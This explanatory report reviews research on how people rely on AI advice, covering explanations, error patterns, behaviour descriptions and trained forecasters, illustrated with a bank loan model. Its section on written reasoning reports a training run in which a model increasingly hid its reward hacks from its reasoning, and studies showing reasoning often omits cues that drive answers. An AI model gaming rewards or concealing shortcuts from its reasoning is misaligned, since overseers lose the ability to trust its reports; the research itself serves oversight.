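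A plain accuracy figure may be more useful than an explanation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews. People who knew the model's accuracy were better at judging when to defer to it than people who saw a heatmap of important words. The accuracy figure is the same for every review, but people's confidence in their own answers varies, and the figure gives them something to compare it with. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who is 60% sure of their own answer should defer to it, but not if they are justifiably 99% sure.

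### Whether checking is worth the effort

An officer has to check a model's recommendations to catch its errors, but she has less reason to check when the model is more accurate. Suppose a thorough check takes ten minutes and always exposes a wrong recommendation. On average, she will find one error every 100 minutes if the model is 90% accurate, but only one about every 17 hours if it is 99% accurate.

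In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a mathematical model of this problem, in which people can either follow an AI's advice or make the effort to work out the answer themselves. As the AI gets better, they do this less, and at some point a better AI can lead to worse joint decisions. He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each read 44 CVs and decided which candidates had enough mathematical ability for a software job. The CVs described real participants in an international survey that had tested their maths, so he could score every decision.

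He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was about 75% accurate, about 85% accurate, or always right, and told those with an AI how good it was. They practised on 12 candidates with feedback, and their next 32 decisions counted. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% AI and spent less time on each candidate. They also did worse on a score that combined each decision with how confident the recruiter was in it. They made fewer correct decisions too, but that difference was not statistically significant.

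In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the study, Collins (2024) calculates accuracy rates from its regression results. Recruiters were right about 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, as would a recruiter who accepted all its advice without paying attention, so Collins thinks the bigger problem is that recruiters interfered with it. Recruiters using the better AI scored more than ten points below it, so they must have rejected its correct advice for at least 10 of every 100 candidates.

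Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference between the two groups. The instructions stated a higher accuracy for the better AI but also described it more warmly, and the result was only just statistically significant. He is more confident in the findings about time and effort. People do seem to check a better AI less, but this experiment is weak evidence that they make worse decisions as a result.

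People working with an AI are often less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination tended to do well where people alone were better than the AI, and badly where the AI alone was better. A bank whose model is more accurate than its officers is therefore less likely to benefit from combining the two.

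People's attention responds to incentives. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. How often people followed wrong advice depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against what they might gain, so overreliance isn't just an unavoidable bias. An explanation that takes longer to study than the problem itself will therefore probably go unread.

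In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, reliance improved when a second opinion was available or when the design forced people to engage with the problem, for example by making them answer before they saw the advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggested having people answer first, after their apartment experiments. But Schemmer and colleagues point out that people may become attached to an answer once they have given it, which could explain why their participants so rarely switched. Answering first may therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

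Warnings have a similar problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlights on the words the AI was least certain of, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at judging when to rely on the AI. Some people became more confident after relying on it badly.

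Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as the bank's loan model, so that the people who oversee them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If the bank responded by reminding its officers that the model makes mistakes, their decisions could get worse. An officer who had been following all 1,000 recommendations and reacted by rejecting 100 at random would reverse about 90 right ones and 10 wrong ones, and her accuracy would fall from 90% to 82%.

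Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to override its outputs. Understanding the limitations is the more useful part, because it might help an officer judge which outputs to doubt.

### Checking the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify that the AI's answer is correct. In their view, it matters little whether the explanation describes the AI's reasoning.

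Their clearest example is a maze. If an AI only says that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze or take its word. If it also draws the route, the person can follow the line and see whether it hits a wall. This takes much less time than finding the route, so the person can catch the AI's errors and work only on the mazes where it failed. But a route that runs into a wall shows only that the explanation is bad, since there might be another way through.

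Whether people can verify an AI's answer from its explanation depends on the question as well as the type of explanation. If an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Einstein was born and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If the AI calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, the reader learns what the AI used but not whether the review is positive, since the next paragraph might call the film terrible.

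Fok and Weld looked at 29 decision tasks from published experiments. By their count, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of the tasks, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. That happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and it was unclear whether the explanations had helped in those three. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, for example, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

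The pattern is striking, but the two researchers decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the experiments' results. Someone who judged the explanations without seeing the results might classify them differently. The five successes were also mostly question-answering tasks and a maze, which may differ from loans and medical treatments in ways other than whether explanations allow verification.

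Even so, the theory explains why describing a model's reasoning so often fails to help. When a model makes a mistake for a believable reason, the explanation makes the mistake look sound. A model can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who rejects the reason may reject the right answer with it. An explanation helps most when it exposes an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis that relies on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld believe such cases are rare.

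*Show me the evidence*, a January 2026 paper by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, looks at evidence that people can check. It reports an experiment in which 208 people each used an AI system to fact-check eight claims, such as whether a windmill could ever generate as much energy as it took to build. The system gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and it was right about half of the claims. For each claim, people chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

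Everyone could open two documents that the system had used as evidence. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw neither.

| | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

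The groups did not differ significantly in which verdicts they used, so the explanations had no clear effect. But all three groups were about twice as likely to use a right verdict as a wrong one, and so did far better than the people who judged hotel reviews. Participants said they had used the evidence more often than anything else, and all but three of the 208 opened at least one document.

The evidence may well explain this result, but because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. Fact-checking may also be easier than spotting fake reviews. And choosing to do more research is a milder step than rejecting a verdict, so people might have been less careful if they had needed to commit to the opposite answer.

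Two other findings suggest that people can rely on explanations, or on their trust in the system, instead of checking the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. People who trusted the system more also relied more on its verdicts and less on the evidence, although that link was fairly weak. When the researchers first piloted the task, they asked whether each claim was true, and people often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers had to change the question to get people to consider its advice.

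A loan officer can verify less. She can compare the income on an application with a payslip, and if the model refused someone over three missed payments, she can check whether the applicant missed three. These checks catch errors in the data, but no document available today shows whether the applicant will repay over the next five years.

### When an account of the whole model might help

Fok and Weld's theory covers explanations of whole models and of single outputs, but researchers have mostly tested explanations of single outputs. Wang and Yin (2021), a study that Schemmer and colleagues summarize, tested both. Showing people how much each feature mattered to the model overall had no effect on appropriate reliance, while showing how much each feature mattered to a single output improved it.

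There is good reason to expect this, because a global explanation is the same for every applicant. The officer can't use it to tell right outputs from wrong ones unless she combines it with information about the individual applicant. She could do that in at least three situations.

The simplest case is when the right answer follows from a rule. Suppose the bank's policy is to refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and it trusts the model only to apply this policy. An officer with a complete and readable explanation of the model can verify it by comparing the explanation with the policy once. She can find any difference and know exactly which applications it affects. But if the whole task is a rule she can apply by hand, the bank doesn't need a complicated model for it.

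She might also know something that the model doesn't take into account. For example, the applicant may have shown her a contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. If the output already reflects the new job, she would count it twice by raising her estimate. If a complete explanation shows that nothing about future income affects the output, she has a reason to reconsider a refusal. A short explanation that lists only the most important features might leave her unsure, but a list of the model's inputs would often be enough.

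The most promising situation is one where people can recognise a model's general weakness in a particular case. Fok and Weld mention photographers who use automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it is unreliable. The officer who reversed the recommendations for all 120 self-employed applicants was in the same position. She gained because two in three of those recommendations were wrong, which is above the threshold.

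She could easily know about a weakness that doesn't reach the threshold. If only 40 of the 120 recommendations were wrong, she would be right that the model struggles with self-employed people, but she would still do worse by reversing all 120. Her knowledge would instead help her decide which applicants' accounts to spend an hour reviewing. A description of where the model errs could do the same without explaining how it works.

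People can also fail to use a relevant fact that they can see, as their mistakes about the three-bathroom apartment showed. So a bank that finds a weakness in its model would do better to have a program flag the affected applications than to show officers the explanation and hope they apply it.

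## Predicting a model's behaviour without a full explanation

A bank can flag the applications its model is likely to get wrong without telling its officers why the model fails on them. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) treat explanation as a way to predict how a system will behave, and hold that trust depends on being able to predict this. They point out that researchers often grade an explanation by the accuracy of the predictions it allows. If they are right, anything else that lets people predict the system's behaviour equally well could support trust too.

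The loan officer mostly needs to predict when the model will be wrong. She seldom needs to predict its output, because she sees it on her screen.

### Errors that follow a simple pattern

Suppose two loan models are equally accurate, and each misjudges 100 of 1,000 applicants. One fails on every self-employed applicant under 30 and on nobody else, while the other's mistakes follow no pattern that a person could describe. A loan officer could sum up the first model's weakness in one sentence and remember it.

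Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the term "error boundary" for the division between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong. They expected people to work better with a model whose error boundary is simple, meaning that a few features describe it, and clean, meaning that the model always fails on one side and never on the other.

The researchers tested this with a game. Objects passed along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judged whether each was defective. Players could accept Marvin's verdict or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a right verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting a verdict therefore earned more on average than pressing the button only if the verdict had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers generated the rule for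 defects at random, so players could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin failed.

One player's record shows how people learned. Marvin failed on every small circle. She lost money on a small red one and stopped accepting Marvin's verdicts on small red circles, then lost more on small blue ones. She worked out that colour made no difference only after several further losses. She made most of her mistakes before the 45th object.

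Players earned more when one combination of features, such as "red and square", described Marvin's errors than when two were needed. They generally earned less when the objects had more features. If Marvin failed only on objects that fit the pattern, players chose better with practice, even when Marvin was right about some of those objects. But when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fit the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, only about half of the players chose well, and practice hardly helped.

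The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Outside the pattern, accepting a verdict that was right 85% of the time earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents if Marvin never failed there. Players therefore had much less to gain from learning the pattern. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, so the results may overstate how well people in general would do.

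They recommend that developers consider the pattern of a model's errors as well as its accuracy, and accept a slightly less accurate model if people can better predict its failures. The pattern also has to stay the same over time. In a related study, they found that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make people's decisions worse if the new model fails in cases the old one got right.

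The bank could easily run into this problem. With the old model, the officer made 940 right decisions by reversing its recommendation for all 120 self-employed applicants. Suppose the bank installs a better model, which is right for 930 applicants and wrong for 30 of the self-employed and 40 of the others. If nobody tells the officer and she keeps reversing the recommendations for the self-employed, she will be right about only 30 of them and 840 of the others, so her total will fall from 940 to 870.

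People who know a model's weakness can sometimes avoid triggering it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a battle game alongside AIs that the researchers had rigged to fail in certain situations. One AI stopped attacking when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could lure the enemy elsewhere before switching the AI on. Players who understood the AI better also did better in the game, though skilled players may be better at both. The paper also suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may make a better partner than a capable one that nobody can predict.

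*Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) says that little research has compared how different patterns of errors affect people who work with AI.

### Telling people where a model fails

Marvin's players learned from losses of a few cents, but a loan officer would have to wait years to see which borrowers default. The bank could teach her faster by testing the model and telling her where it fails.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions. One of their examples is "our system incorrectly flags marketing emails as spam 53% of the time". A description covers what the model does with a certain kind of input, but not why. They recommend short descriptions that people can act on, limited to common or serious failures. Developers could try to fix the failures instead, but fixing one problem in a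 neural network often creates others, and the data needed may be expensive.

The researchers gave 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or naming birds. A third worked alone, a third had advice from an AI, and a third had the advice and also saw a description whenever an item belonged to a group the AI was weak on. Each person judged 30 items. The researchers simulated the AI so they could set its accuracy at 95% on 20 ordinary items, 40% on five from one weak group and 20% on five from another. They told people it was 90% accurate overall, although it was only 73% accurate on these 30 items.

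| Task | Weak groups | Overall accuracy with AI and descriptions, compared with no AI | Accuracy on the weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | Higher, by 6 to 22 points | No clear difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher, by 0 to 16 points | Higher for woodpeckers than with AI alone |

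The overall gains are less impressive than they look, because they compare people who had an AI and descriptions with people who had neither. The group with descriptions was not significantly more accurate overall than the group with the AI alone in any task. But each group had about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The woodpecker results are the best evidence that the descriptions themselves helped. People could tell the two species apart without help, but did worse when they saw the AI's mistaken advice. When a description warned them that the AI confused the two, they did well again. Cabrera and colleagues also think that descriptions led people to rely more on the AI for ordinary items, where it was nearly always right. This is plausible, but people with the AI alone also did better on those items than people without it, and the reported tests don't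 show that descriptions improved their results further.

In the hotel review task, people failed to use information that would have helped them. Each review had only two possible answers, so if the AI is right on 20% of a certain kind of review, people should choose the opposite of what it recommends. Someone who followed the AI on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten others would have judged 26 of the 30 correctly, or 87%. Yet the group with descriptions was less accurate than the AI alone, at 73%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the descriptions weren't easy enough to act on. The bank should therefore tell its officers what to do about a weakness ("review these accounts by hand") as well as how often the model fails.

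Descriptions made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the AI. The descriptions may still be useful, because a good one should make people rely on the AI more in some cases and less in others.

Someone still has to find the groups of cases that the model handles poorly. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a method developed by Mozannar and others could help with failures that no developer has described. The method finds regions of similar cases around a model's mistakes and uses examples from those regions to teach people. Explanations can also help find these groups, as one did with the self-employed applicants.

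In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose a similar division of labour. They accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, but they want researchers to stop offering users after-the-fact explanations of black-box models as a reason to trust them. Instead, they want qualified experts to verify the models' predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

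### Reasoning that a model writes out

Many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like the explanation people want. A loan model might write that the applicant has a steady income but that two late payments outweigh it. If the text described how the model reached its answer, a loan officer could use it to predict the model's recommendation if one late payment turned out to be a clerical error.

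Levy and colleagues collect evidence that a model's written reasoning often doesn't describe how it reached its answer. Researchers have planted cues in questions, such as a hint about the answer, and found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Others have altered the reasoning partway through and often got the same final answer. Some models reach correct answers after writing unintelligible reasoning. In an earlier study, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg found that models don't use the steps in their reasoning the way a human reader would predict. More capable models don't reliably produce more faithful reasoning.

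Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned in its reasoning at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end, according to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

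Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought a growing problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. This was one small run that didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

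A bank might penalise its model for mentioning applicants' postcodes in its reasoning, hoping to stop it from using them. The model might then stop mentioning postcodes but continue to use them.

The text can still be useful. Even at the end of Google's run, the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. An officer who reads that the model took a shortcut has good reason to doubt its answer, but if the reasoning mentions no shortcut, she has only weak evidence that the model didn't take one.

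### Training one model to forecast another

Levy and colleagues propose treating the written reasoning as data instead of reading it as an explanation. They train a second model, a behaviour forecaster, on single runs of the first model. Each run consists of a question, the reasoning and an answer. From one run, the forecaster predicts what would happen in other runs that nobody has carried out. There are two quantities to predict:

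- **Rerun consistency** is the probability that another run on the same question would give the same answer. It is often below 100%, because language models choose their words partly at random.
- **Counterfactual sensitivity** is how much less likely the answer would become if someone removed a particular part of the question.

Nobody has to label the training data by hand. The researchers get the labels by running the first model many times:

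1. They run each question ten times and record the answers.
2. For rerun consistency, they label each run with the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. If nine runs out of ten say "refuse", each of the nine gets 8/9, or about 0.89, and the odd one out gets 0.
3. For counterfactual sensitivity, they keep only questions on which at least 70% of the runs agree. They remove one part of the question, run the shortened version ten times, and repeat this for every other part.
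4. They calculate each part's sensitivity from how much rarer the original answer became.

Write *c* for the share of the original runs that gave the answer, and *c*₋ₛ for the share that gave it after the researchers removed part *s*. Then

sensitivity of *s* = (*c* − *c*₋ₛ) / *c*, or 0 if this is negative.

Suppose the bank uses a reasoning model that reads applications written in ordinary sentences. For one applicant, the model recommends refusal in 9 of 10 runs. When the bank deletes the sentence about late payments, the model recommends refusal in only 3 of 10. The sentence's sensitivity is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or about 0.67. Dividing by 0.9 means that a sentence scores 1 if deleting it eliminates all refusals, even though the model didn't refuse every time with the sentence included.

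Now suppose deleting a sentence about the applicant's steady job raises refusals from 9 to 10. The formula gives −0.11, which becomes 0. The score therefore can't distinguish a sentence that made no difference from one that counted in the applicant's favour. Ten runs are also a small sample, so deleting an irrelevant sentence could easily change the count from 9 to 7 by chance, giving that sentence a score of 0.22.

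Levy and colleagues tested the method on factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia (a dataset called FEVEROUS), logic puzzles (RuleTaker) and mathematical word problems (TreeCut). They mainly forecast the behaviour of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose training data is public, so they could check that it hadn't trained on the test questions. They also tried a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, on the first two datasets. Each forecaster started as a copy of the model it would forecast, with a new output layer, and the researchers retrained the whole network. To predict sensitivity, the forecaster processed the question again after the reasoning and the answer, so that its score for each part could depend on both.

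For comparison, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs and did the same prediction task without any training for it. The researchers chose them as strong readers because such models match people at basic reading tasks, but didn't test any people. The table gives Spearman correlations between the predictions and the labels, where 1 means both rank the cases in the same order and 0 means no relationship between the rankings.

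| | Sensitivity, OLMo | Consistency, OLMo | Sensitivity, Qwen | Consistency, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.731 | 0.571 | 0.653 | 0.740 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.305 | 0.417 | 0.224 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.308 | 0.522 | 0.267 |

The forecaster did better in every column, but for OLMo its lead on sensitivity was small. Its lead on OLMo's consistency was large and came mostly from the logic puzzles, where it scored 0.627, compared with 0.245 for GPT-5.4 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the Wikipedia claims, Claude did slightly better than the forecaster (0.607 to 0.580). None of them predicted consistency well on the mathematical problems, where the forecaster scored only 0.140.

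To test which information the forecaster relied on, Levy and colleagues trained versions that were given less of each run. Without the reasoning, the correlation for consistency fell from 0.568 to 0.316, so the reasoning text contains information about whether an answer will recur. For sensitivity, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714. These figures show a substantial drop only for consistency, although Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning hurts both tasks substantially.

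A version given only the question scored 0.348 on consistency, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 and Claude, which were given everything. GPT-5.4 and Claude may have done badly partly because they had no information about which questions make OLMo's answers unstable, and not only because the reasoning was misleading. A fairer test of reading would give them some labelled examples first.

The researchers estimate that the forecaster, once trained, needs less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that the two readers use. Most of the computing goes into building it. To label one question with 20 removable sentences, the bank would run its model 210 times, ten for the original question and ten for each version with one sentence removed. It would need thousands of such questions, and new labels whenever it replaced the model.

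### Whether a forecaster can be trusted

Forecasters do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. When Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster on two of the datasets and tested it on the third, its predictions of consistency had correlations of 0.242 on the Wikipedia claims, 0.118 on the mathematical problems and 0.005 on the logic puzzles, the last of which is no better than guessing. After brief extra training on the new dataset, these rose to 0.539, 0.193 and 0.438. Predictions of sensitivity transferred better, with correlations of 0.368 to 0.650 before the extra training and 0.641 to 0.846 after.

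Smaller changes hurt performance less. A forecaster trained on other claims from the Wikipedia dataset still did better than both readers on numerical claims that were not in its training data. Levy and colleagues also adapted a sensitivity forecaster to predict whether a model would have answered differently without a planted hint. It scored 0.800, but Claude scored 0.768 by reading, so a reader who sees the hint and looks for its effect does nearly as well.

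Even with a perfect forecast, the officer wouldn't know whether a recommendation is right. A model that misreads a payslip the same way every time is perfectly consistent on it. A sensitivity of 0.67 shows that the refusal depended heavily on the late payments, but not whether late payments are good evidence that this applicant will default. The forecast also doesn't meet Jacovi and Miller's conditions for intrinsic trust, since the officer never learns the model's reasoning.

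The forecasts could still help her decide where to spend her time. The bank could send her the recommendations least likely to recur and point out the sentence that mattered most to each one, so that she can check that fact first. LIME provides much the same information.

Sensitivity scores could also mislead a bank that wanted to show its model ignores applicants' sex. If an application reveals the applicant's sex in two sentences, deleting either one may not change the model's output, because the other is still there. Both would then score 0, even if the model relied on the information. The bank would have to delete both sentences together to find out.

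The forecaster is itself a large network that nobody can read, about the same size as the model it forecasts, so the bank now has two black boxes to trust. But it can test the forecasts directly, which it can't do with an explanation of a black box. It can check a consistency forecast the same day by running the model again. Rerunning 50 random applications a month, ten times each, would take only 500 runs.

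A test of the forecasts should check the predicted percentages as well as the ranking, because a forecaster can rank applications correctly and still overestimate the consistency of all of them. Across recommendations with a forecast consistency of 90%, about 90% of new runs should give the same answer.

This reply works for behaviour that the bank has thought to measure, on the kinds of application it already receives. A mechanistic explanation might reveal a problem that nobody had thought to forecast. Rerunning the model also can't show whether an applicant will repay, so a forecaster that predicted the model's mistakes would need repayment records, which are slow to accumulate, just like any other test of the model's accuracy.
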